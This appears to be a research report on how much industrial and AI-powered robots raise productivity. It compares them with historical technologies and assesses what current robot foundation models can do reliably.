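The Spanish survey also records whether a firm uses robots but not how many, as *Robot Adoption at German Plants* points out, so a workshop with one robot counts the same as a car plant with hundreds. In the US Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey, only about 2 percent of firms reported using robots, though large firms were much more likely to do so. A gain at a typical adopter is therefore weak evidence of a gain across the whole country.

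### Weaker results after 2007

The number of robots grew much faster after 2007, but their measured effect on productivity seems to have shrunk. Almeida and Sequeira extended Graetz and Michaels's data to 2017 and found that the effect more than halved in the later decade. Capello and colleagues found no effect in 260 European regions between 2013 and 2017, and suggested that workers had moved from manufacturing into less productive sectors. Bekhtiar and colleagues' estimates for 2010 to 2015, however, are about as large as those for the earlier period, but too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

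Several studies have found that robots raised productivity in China, by far the largest buyer of robots. One of them, by Du and Lin, found that total factor productivity first falls as robot use increases, then rises. Early spending on training and redesign could explain the initial fall.

*Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025), the most thorough attempt to combine this evidence, draws on 1,849 estimates from 85 studies. Of those estimates, 57 percent were positive and statistically significant, and only 3 percent were negative and significant. Schneider nevertheless concludes that robots have so far given productivity "at best, a small boost".

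The main reason is publication bias. Researchers and journals prefer clear positive results, so the published studies are not a fair sample of what researchers found. Schneider noticed that results cluster just above the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Imprecise studies also tend to report larger effects than precise ones, whereas chance alone would make their estimates too high as often as too low. In one statistical model, a significant positive result was almost 20 times as likely to be published as a significant negative one.

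Schneider expresses most results as partial correlations, which measure how closely robots and productivity move together on a scale from −1 to 1. The simple average was 0.09. Giving more weight to precise studies reduced it to 0.01, and correcting for publication bias lowered it slightly more. By the convention Schneider uses, anything under 0.07 is too weak to count as a small effect.

A correlation can be weak even when the effect is valuable, if productivity varies a great deal for other reasons. But about half of the estimates also allow a more direct calculation. After correction for publication bias, they imply that 10 percent more robots raise productivity by about 0.03 percent. At that rate, the rise in robot density between 1993 and 2007 would have raised productivity by 0.3 percent in total, or about 0.02 points a year. That is much closer to the cost-based estimates than to 0.36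 points, even though Schneider excluded growth accounting studies.

Schneider also works for VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, whose members include robot manufacturers, so a bias towards finding little benefit seems unlikely. The pooled estimates are weaker for data from after 2007, and weaker for industries than for firms. They are slightly stronger for developing and emerging countries. Schneider interprets the overall pattern as diminishing returns from automating the easiest tasks first.

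### A few industries with standard work

Bekhtiar and colleagues' figures show how unevenly robots spread. These are averages across countries, in robots per million hours worked.

| Industry | 1993 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | 13.42 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | 4.50 |
| Metal | 2.37 | 4.04 |
| Electronics | 0.95 | 2.26 |
| Food | 0.34 | 1.55 |
| Textiles | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Agriculture | 0.01 | 0.04 |
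| Construction | 0.01 | 0.03 |

By 2007, transport equipment had more than 400 times as many robots per hour worked as construction. If the industries that use robots most heavily produce 4 percent of GDP, robots would have to raise those industries' annual productivity growth by 2.5 percentage points to reach the threshold.

Robots stayed in these industries because of setup costs as well as physical difficulty. Setting up a scripted robot for a new task costs roughly the same whether the factory makes a hundred units or a million. Suppose programming and fixtures cost $200,000. A plant that makes 200,000 identical car doors pays $1 per door for setup, while a workshop that makes 200 custom doors pays $1,000 per door. If learned control reduced the setup cost to $2,000, the workshop would pay $10 per door, and robots could become worthwhile for many of the small batches that firms still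 make by hand.

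## How large and how slow earlier waves were: steam, electricity, tractors and computers

Steam, electricity, tractors and computers spread much further than conventional robots have, and economic historians have estimated how much each added to national productivity and how long that took. Three of the four had their largest effect 40 to 45 years after the first commercial sales, and steam took about 80 years. The reasons for the delay differed, and only some would also delay the impact of robots that can work in existing buildings.

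### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam power added to British labour productivity growth from then until 1910. The estimates combine the effects of more engines per worker and cheaper power.

The saving from cheaper steam power can be calculated in the same way as the saving from robots earlier in this report. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00, after adjusting for inflation. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving came to £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

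The table shows both effects together, in percentage points of annual growth.

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam engines in mines and factories did not pass the threshold of 0.1 points until after 1850 because steam power was too expensive. A textile mill near Manchester paid £20.40 a year for one horsepower in 1800 and the same in 1830, when Britain got as much power from water as from steam. High-pressure engines needed much less coal, so Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, used them early in the century. In textile mills, the engines did not pay until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. By 1870 a horsepower cost £8 a year. Even then, mining and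 cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

Railways had a measurable effect much sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and railways added 0.16 points a year over the next two decades. By 1855, Britain's railway capital was worth 30 percent of GDP. An equivalent investment in robots in the United States today would be about $9 trillion.

Crafts's figures leave out spillovers, the gains that steam brought to firms that did not pay for them. For example, the Corliss engine, which first ran in Britain in 1861, gave such steady power that it helped factories grow larger and cluster together. Crafts thinks such gains were negligible before 1850 and may have been important afterwards, so including them would raise the peak without shortening the delay. Steam took nearly 50 years to show up in US productivity statistics, according to Chicago Booth's *Why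 Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened a commercial power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories did not get their main benefit from electricity until the 1920s. The design of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. One engine turned a long shaft, and belts and smaller shafts carried the motion to every machine. History News Network describes how owners therefore stacked the workshops on several floors around the engine and had to place some machines near it even when that didn't suit the flow of work.

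Factories switched to electricity in three steps:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Productivity barely improved.
2. They then installed several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. Engineers called this "group drive". A firm could do it by adding motors to the equipment it already had.
3. Finally, they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement known as "unit drive". Walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so firms could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

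In the new buildings, materials moved faster and with less carrying back and forth. A firm could also change one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that electricity's energy savings mattered less than the extra output it allowed from the same labour and capital.

Electric motors drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery in 1899, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. David attributed the delay to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", as quoted in Faster, Please's *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*. An owner whose steam-driven mill could run for another 20 years could save a little by adding motors, but would usually lose money by replacing the mill.

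David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year in that decade, after about 30 years below 1 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Capital productivity also rose most in the industries that electrified most.

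These figures allow only a rough estimate of the national effect. If manufacturing produced a quarter of national output, an acceleration of 4 to 5 points in that sector added 1.0 to 1.2 points a year to national productivity growth.

Electricity was not the only cause of this acceleration. Ford's assembly line and new chemical processes spread in the same years. Labour had also become expensive, because the war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to reorganise. But even if electricity accounted for only half of the acceleration, its contribution would still have been 0.5 to 0.6 points a year, well above steam's peak.

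### Tractors

Tractors are a useful comparison for robots because they replaced a lot of physical work and did not need new buildings. American farmers could buy tractors from 1902, but farms had only about 1,000 petrol tractors in 1910, and tractors did not finish replacing horses until about 1960.

The early tractors described in *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and could only plough and thresh, and only where the ground was hard and dry. Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first successful small tractor, and by then prices had fallen below $1,000. The Farmall of 1925 stood high enough off the ground to weed between rows of growing crops, so it could do many more of a horse's jobs. Rubber tyres followed in 1932. The design settled in about 1934, and sales rose quickly from 1935 despite the Depression.

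Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, model farmers who choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and labour each year. Given the actual wages, prices and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, the model closely reproduces the slow spread of tractors. Many economists have thought that farmers were too slow to buy them, perhaps because they could not borrow or because their farms were too small, but the model includes no such obstacles.

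Two changes drive this result:

- Tractors improved. The quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. If the model holds quality at its 1910 level, it predicts far fewer tractors than farmers actually bought.
- Labour became more expensive. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and doubled in the 1940s. Horses needed a lot of labour, so higher wages made them expensive to use. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s.

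The price of horses themselves hardly mattered. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so the test is how well it fits the years in between. The model also predicts the fall in farm employment reasonably well, although they did not use that fall to set the parameters.

Steckel and White estimated the gain to the country by asking how much poorer Americans would have been in 1954 if farmers had kept the horses and mules of 1910 but had the better seed and fertiliser of 1954. Farms would have needed 14.4 million workers instead of about 6 million. The country would have lost the output of those extra workers in other jobs, worth $27.8 billion at the average wage in goods-producing industries. The animals would also have eaten the crops from about 22 of every 100 acres. Smaller adjustments brought the total to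 $29.2 billion, or 8.0 percent of national income. Spread over 44 years, that is a little under 0.2 percentage points a year.

This estimate may overstate the effect of tractors. It assumes that without them an acre would have needed as many workers in 1954 as in 1910, so it attributes to tractors labour that trucks, electricity or better methods saved. An earlier estimate by Olmstead and Rhode, which mostly covered faster fieldwork, put the saving at only 850,000 workers by 1944. But Steckel and White consider their figure conservative, partly because it leaves out the higher yields that farmers got by planting and harvesting at the best time. If tractors account for half of the 8 percent, their average contribution was about 0.1 points a year, which is at the threshold.

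### Computers and the Solow paradox

The US Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, in 1951. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) starts from this mismatch, which became known as the Solow paradox.

Crafts reports US growth accounting figures by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The table rearranges these figures, which are in percentage points of annual growth. "Computing" includes software and telecoms equipment.

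| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing equipment per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Higher productivity in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total from computing | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

On these figures, computing already accounted for half of productivity growth when Solow made the remark. Total growth was low because everything else added little. Everything else contributed about the same after 1995, so computing accounts for the whole acceleration. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), which had earlier compared computing with steam and electricity, also found that computing's contribution was relatively large before 1995.

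That doesn't quite settle the matter, because growth accounting assumes that each computer earned its cost. If firms had wasted their money on computers, the first row of the table would be the same and the loss would appear under "everything else". The computing figures also adjust prices for quality in a way the steam figures don't, which Crafts calculates adds nearly 0.2 points a year. Without that adjustment, computing's contribution in 1974–90 would still have been about 0.5 points, higher than steam's peak of 0.38.

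A large part of computing's contribution came from making better equipment at lower cost. A country that imports its robots would not have the equivalent gain in its own productivity figures, but it would still benefit from cheaper machines.

The surge lasted about a decade, and then productivity growth slowed while computers kept improving. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, slides for a talk, Syverson (2022) counted slower productivity growth after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, for example, productivity growth fell from 2.2 percent a year to 1.2 percent.

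### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that major new technologies make measured productivity look too low at first and too high later. A new machine often yields little without complementary investment in redesign, software, training and integration. Statisticians record the machine as investment but miss much of the rest, such as the hours staff spend learning new procedures, even though the benefits last for years.

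The packing firm from the first section produces value added of $1,000,000 a year with 20,000 hours of work. If it moves a tenth of its effort from packing to redesigning its processes for two years, it loses $200,000 of output in total. From the third year everybody goes back to packing, and the better processes return 15 percent a year on the $200,000, or $30,000. For simplicity, the example leaves out what the robots cost and produce.

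| Year | Measured value added | Unmeasured investment | True output | Measured output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $50.00 |
| 1 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $45.00 |
| 2 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $45.00 |
| 3 | $1,030,000 | $0 | $1,030,000 | $51.50 |
| 4 | $1,030,000 | $0 | $1,030,000 | $51.50 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the first year and jumps by 14 percent in the third, tracing roughly a J over time and ending 3 percent above its starting point. But true output never fell, and the 3 percent gain is an ordinary return on an investment that nobody recorded.

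For a whole economy, the error in total factor productivity growth is roughly:

understatement = unmeasured investment per dollar of measured investment × measured investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

When a technology is new, investment in it grows faster than the existing stock, so the official figures understate productivity growth. Later the stock grows faster than investment, and the figures overstate it. Once both grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

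The formula also shows that the J-curve can't currently be hiding a large effect of robots on productivity. A year's installations of industrial robots are worth about 0.015 percent of world output. If each dollar of robots required $10 of unmeasured investment, and spending on robots was growing 20 percentage points faster than the stock of robots, official figures would understate productivity growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year.

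Computing is a much larger case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American total factor productivity for unmeasured investment connected with software, hardware and research. Their estimate is 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, which implies that official growth was understated by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Growth was also understated before 2004, so the adjustment does little to explain why it slowed.

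The size of the hidden investment is hard to establish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it by comparing a company's stock market value with the value of its recorded assets. But investors may also pay more for a company because it has little competition or because they are too optimistic. In its first years, a technology that will never deliver benefits can also look the same as one whose benefits are still to come.

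### Early losses at American factories that adopted AI

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual businesses, using surveys they helped the Census Bureau design. AI-powered robots are only part of what they measured, because their definition of AI also covers machine vision, self-driving carts, and software for jobs such as forecasting sales and scheduling maintenance. About 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the obstacles to using AI that managers cited most often were cost and the lack of a suitable use.

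Plants that used more AI had lower productivity at first. In 2021, plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after allowing for differences in size, management and other technology. A separate comparison of the same firms from 2012 to 2017 found a fall of about 2 percent.

A third method gave a loss of 44 percent. Like Graetz and Michaels's study of industrial robots, it used an instrument, in this case based on whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise. The result applies only to the plants where expertise decided whether they used much AI, about 3 percent of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues do not treat it as typical. It could also be misleading if plants that lack AI expertise are worse run in other ways.

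Sales, employment and output per worker grew faster from 2017 to 2021 at firms that were using AI by 2017. This fits the J-curve, but the data include only firms that survived, so they probably overstate the average benefit of adopting AI early.

The early losses also seem to be more than a measurement problem. Plants that adopted AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old did worst. Many of them dropped management routines that had worked well, such as having production staff review performance figures, and McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of these plants' productivity loss to that change.

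### The four cases compared

The contributions in this table come from different methods, so only large differences between them mean much.

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US factories) | Tractors (US) | Computers (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1769, Watt's patent | 1882, power station in Manhattan | 1902, first commercial models | 1951, UNIVAC |
| Start of the main gain | About 1850 | About 1920 | About 1940 | About 1995 |
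| Delay | 80 years | 40 years | 40 years | 45 years |
| Contribution, in percentage points a year | 0.38 at its peak | 0.5 to 1.2 in the 1920s | 0.1 to 0.2 on average, 1910–54 | 1.79 at its peak |
| What had to change first | Cheaper power from high-pressure engines; a railway network | New factory buildings; cheaper power from utilities | Better tractors; higher wages | Cheaper and better equipment; new ways of working |

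All four technologies eventually passed the threshold of 0.1 points a year, though tractors only narrowly passed it on the lower estimate. Industrial robots added about as much as steam did at its peak if Graetz and Michaels's disputed figure of 0.36 points is right, but about as much as steam did before 1830 if Schneider's pooled evidence is closer to the truth.

The delay before a technology's main gain depends on the starting date. Steam's delay is almost 140 years if counted from Thomas Newcomen's first engine in 1712. The delays are much shorter if counted from the first version good enough for general use. The main gain from tractors began about 15 years after the Farmall, and the main gain from steam began about 10 years after the improved boiler. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, stressed that computers need to be judged over a long enough period, and the same applies to robots.

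### Would robots made for existing workplaces spread faster?

The best reason to expect a shorter delay is that many AI-powered robots are meant to fit into existing workplaces. Factory owners put off full electrification because it required a new building. A humanoid that can use the same doors, shelves and tools as a person doesn't require a new building, so a firm could start with a single robot and add others as they prove useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree in principle that new technologies would raise output immediately and measurably if firms did not have to transform their processes to use them.

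Hybrid corn shows how fast a technology can spread when farmers can use it in the same fields with the same equipment. Manuelli and Seshadri cite estimates that its use rose from 10 to 90 percent in 4 to 12 years. They also cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years.

But tractors also worked in existing fields, and they still took decades to spread. A robot that fits the building still has to do the job well and cost less than the worker, and early models may do neither. Firms may also wait if they expect next year's robot to be much better. These delays would come from robot quality and wage levels, so a human-like shape would do little to shorten them.

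A more serious problem is that robots that are easy to install may bring only a small gain. The single large electric motor that replaced the steam engine was also easy to install, and it barely raised productivity. Suppose a factory spends $2 million a year on moving goods between machines. Robots that make the same trips for 30 percent less would save $600,000. A new layout that halves the number of trips would save $1 million even with human workers, and robots would then save another $300,000 on the remaining trips.

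Robots matter more if they allow layouts that would not work with people, just as individual electric motors made single-storey factories practical. Some warehouse robots already do this by fetching goods from dense storage grids with no aisles for people. A humanoid needs roughly as much space as a person, so it allows less change to the layout. Its human-like size makes it easy to adopt but may limit its eventual economic benefit.

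The factories that McElheran and colleagues studied also suggest that buildings are only part of the problem. AI software doesn't need a new building, yet productivity fell when plants adopted it, especially at older plants with established routines. Robots would also need training, software and supervision, and integration fees add to the cost of each one. Optimists can reply that forecasting software changes how a whole plant makes decisions, whereas a robot that takes over one person's station may leave everybody else's work much the same. That seems plausible for simple, separate tasks such as loading a machine, but less so where workers constantly help each other and deal with exceptions.

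Robots made for existing workplaces will probably produce gains sooner than electricity did, because firms won't have to wait for old buildings to wear out. The early gains would come mainly from cheaper labour on existing tasks, so they would depend on the cost savings and fleet sizes calculated earlier. Larger gains from redesign would come later, probably first at new sites, where firms can plan the layout around robots.

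## What robots can do reliably, and why transfer matters

Robots with learned control already pick goods in warehouses, unload containers and carry loads around buildings with little human help. They are much less reliable at work that needs precision or many steps, and most have demonstrated their skills only with the objects and in the places used in training. The savings from using robots in existing workplaces depend on how quickly they improve in both respects, because a robot that often fails or needs retraining for every job saves little labour.

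### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a model trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots in particular tasks. One common kind is the vision-language-action model, which Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, describe as a network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm. It works in a loop:

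1. Cameras on the robot take pictures. The model receives them together with an instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove".
2. The model converts the pictures and the words into numbers and combines them, which links the word "plate" to the part of the picture that shows one.
3. The model puts out a movement. For a simple arm this can be just seven numbers: three for the direction in which the hand should move, three for how it should turn, and one for opening or closing the gripper.
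4. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

Training usually has two stages. The model first learns from text, images and sometimes video, most of which has nothing to do with robots. Then people steer a robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, and the model learns to imitate them. In the simplest version, training adjusts the model to make this error as small as possible:

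error = average of (model's movement − operator's movement)²

The first stage gives the second a head start. In an interview in Scientific American, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson pointed out that before anyone shows such a model how to pick up a teapot, it already has a notion of what a teapot is and that people fill it with water.

Companies differ in what they use for the first stage. *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that 1X starts from models that generate video, SkildAI from simulations of many different robot bodies, and Generalist AI from recordings of real robots. All are betting that broad training works better than training from scratch for each task. The Toyota Research Institute tested this in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and its broadly trained model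 matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

Many robots use two models, because large models are too slow to control balance and grip directly. Berman and colleagues calculated that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested produced fewer than one. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore offers one model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and another that turns each step into movement.

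### Why robot data is scarcer than text

People wrote the text on the internet for their own reasons, and AI developers collected it afterwards. Hardly anyone had a reason to record the motor commands of a robot making a sandwich. A company that wants such recordings has to buy robots and pay people to operate them through each task in real time.

A large language model might train on about 10 trillion words, which would take a person roughly 670 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. A thousand operators controlling robots remotely for 2,000 hours a year each would record 2 million hours of data a year, and would need more than 300 years to reach the same total. An hour of robot data may be more or less useful for training than an hour of text, but no company could close a gap that large with remote control alone, so developers also use video and simulation.

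Imitation also breaks down outside the situations that the operators recorded. If the robot's hand drifts slightly off course, it reaches a position that isn't in the recordings, so its next movement is partly a guess and may take it further off course. More varied recordings reduce this problem, but Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, used less than nine hours of recordings per task for most of the household tasks described below. If nine hours were enough for one table in one room, Holson's rule would imply 90 hours to handle other tables and lighting, and 900 to handle other homes. One further step would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of one operator's work, for a single task. Researchers developing foundation models hope that what a robot learns from one task will reduce the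 data it needs for the next.

### Epoch AI's assessment in February 2026

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on what robots can do without human control, using whichever robot did each task best. They placed each task on a five-step scale:

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
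3. Validated in lab: most of the required skills work with reasonable reliability in controlled settings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality.

The table gives their ratings for six tasks that involve handling objects.

| Task | Rating | Best evidence at the time |
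|---|---|---|
| Picking goods of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Over 99 percent success in real warehouses, perhaps 99.9 percent, according to roboticists |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | One hour by a Figure humanoid, at about 95 percent success and a quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, 75 percent on harder items such as jeans |
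| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100 percent success with four rigid connectors in the open, at 27 seconds each |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | 83 percent success at threading shoelaces, about five times slower than a person |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot that positions planks while a person drives the screws |

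The ratings depend on how broadly Rivière and Denain defined each task. No robot had tried to connect cables inside a cramped computer case, but the Chinese battery maker CATL already uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99 percent reliability at human speed. Similarly, DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, but the clothes in a family's laundry are much less uniform.

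Robots that mainly have to move around were further ahead than those that have to handle objects. They already carried goods through warehouses, delivered food in several cities and inspected underwater pipes. Small errors matter less in this kind of work, because a robot can still cross a room if it is 10 centimetres off its path, but it can't pick up a glass if its hand is off by that much.

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. Transfer is a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. Few demonstrations test it. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key, but apparently only with locks it had trained on. A factory that needed to turn the same key in the same lock all day would do better with a simple scripted machine, so the skill becomes valuable only when the robot can use it with other keys and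 locks.

The best evidence of transfer came from laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and tidied bedrooms that were not in the training data, although often not on the first try. Nobody had tested harder kinds of variation, such as a dishwasher that is nearly full or food that has dried onto the plates.

Robots were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain regard this as less of an obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument works better for homes, where chores like laundry can be done slowly, than for businesses. To match a person's eight-hour shift in 20 hours, a robot must work at 40 percent of human speed or faster. At a quarter of human speed, it would do only five hours' worth of human work.

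Slow robots also have to be very cheap. At a quarter of human speed, the two-shift robot in the earlier fleet calculation would replace $26,000 of labour a year instead of $104,000.

### Later results, task by task

The most important new result on picking comes from car factories. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, while a second model kept track of the overall job. They succeeded 96 percent of the time.

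The trial was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes. The success rate is lower than the 99 percent or more that roboticists report for specialised warehouse robots. The trial still matters because it took place on a real line and the model is not specific to one machine. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the model as able to control anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid.

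In May 2026, Figure followed its one-hour parcel-sorting demonstration with a run of several days. A run that long can expose wear and rare faults that an hour would miss, but the more often staff stepped in, the weaker the evidence that the robots are reliable.

The newest evidence on laundry and other soft objects comes from tests of general-purpose language models, which were not designed mainly for robots. XDOF, a robotics company, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra control real two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was the first in this test to tie a knot and the first to unfold a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts. This is rapid progress, but a robot that fails more than half the time isn't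 ready for paid work.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a wider range of skills, but only in simulation. Each language model controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. The model had five practice attempts per task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, so the test measured some transfer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of 100 attempts.

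Its results varied greatly between tasks. Playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart accounted for 30 of the 61 successes. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Ten attempts per task is also a small sample, since a robot with a true success rate of 74 percent would succeed in all ten about one time in twenty.

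Forecasts of progress in robotics can be very wrong. In September 2025, Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of 15 household challenges for robots, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, a Physical Intelligence robot had completed 11 of the 15, including spreading peanut butter and washing windows.

The robot needed only one success to complete a challenge, and Rivière and Denain report that it succeeded about 52 percent of the time on average. Holson warned that it might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different. The results show that the robot's hardware and training method can produce these skills, which many roboticists had doubted, but they are weak evidence that it could do the tasks every day in a home.

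Robots have also scored much lower on broader household tests. Stanford's AI Index found that they failed about 88 percent of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

### What 95 percent success means at 500 operations an hour

A success rate of 95 percent may sound high, but it can leave a person with almost half the work. Suppose a robot attempts 500 picks an hour and stops after each failure until somebody clears it:

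human minutes per robot-hour = 500 × (1 − success rate) × minutes per stoppage

The table assumes that each stoppage takes one minute to clear.

| Success rate | Stoppages per hour | Human minutes per robot-hour | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 120 |

The last column is a maximum because it assumes that the attendant takes no time to walk between robots and never has two waiting at once.

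If a person can also make 500 picks an hour, each pick takes about seven seconds, so clearing a one-minute stoppage takes as much labour as eight picks. At 95 percent success, the robot stops 25 times per hour of running and saves only 35 minutes of labour. If each stoppage took 2.4 minutes to clear, it would save none. Raising the success rate from 95 to 99 percent saves another 20 minutes of labour per hour, but raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent saves only 4.5 more. The second improvement matters mostly because it lets one person look after ten times as many robots.

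Stoppages also reduce output. If each failure stops the robot for a minute, 500 picks take 85 minutes instead of 60 at a 95 percent success rate, so the robot averages about 350 picks an hour. At 99 percent, it averages about 460.

Long tasks need even higher reliability, because one mistake can spoil all the earlier work. If a robot has a 95 percent chance of success at each of 20 assembly steps and can't correct its errors, only 36 percent of its products come out right. That share rises to 82 percent with 99 percent success at each step, and to 98 percent with 99.9 percent success. This helps explain why picking reached commercial use long before furniture assembly.

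A robot that notices and corrects its own mistakes can need much less human help than its success rate suggests. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run with 99.4 percent success, which implies about five failures, yet nobody had to intervene. The number of human interventions is therefore a better guide to labour costs than the success rate, but developers publish it less often.

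Proving high reliability also takes many attempts. As a rule of thumb, a robot has to complete about 3,000 attempts without failing before one can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. At 500 attempts an hour, that takes six hours. The 30 attempts per task in XDOF's test are enough to show that one model is better than another, but far too few to show that either is ready for a warehouse.

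### Specialised machines and general robots

The most successful AI-powered robots for handling goods are specialised. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and puts them into compartments. It adjusts its grip to handle anything from a book to a bag of sweets, at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't deal with an item. But it can barely move from its position and works in an area without people.

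Stretch, made by Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers onto a conveyor belt. Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000 and think it works faster than a person, although an employee has to bring it to the right place.

Both robots need one kind of transfer because they constantly encounter new objects, but they do the same task in the same kind of place. Their makers could therefore choose a body that suits the task and design the surroundings to fit. A humanoid that moves between jobs always has two hands and legs it must balance on, whether or not the job needs them. Rivière and Denain conclude that the humanoid form is rarely the best for industrial work.

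Specialised robots can be expensive to buy. Stretch costs many times as much as a Unitree G1, which sells for $13,500. But a business cares about the cost of the finished work, and a machine that moves heavy boxes all day can have a low cost per box even at $400,000.

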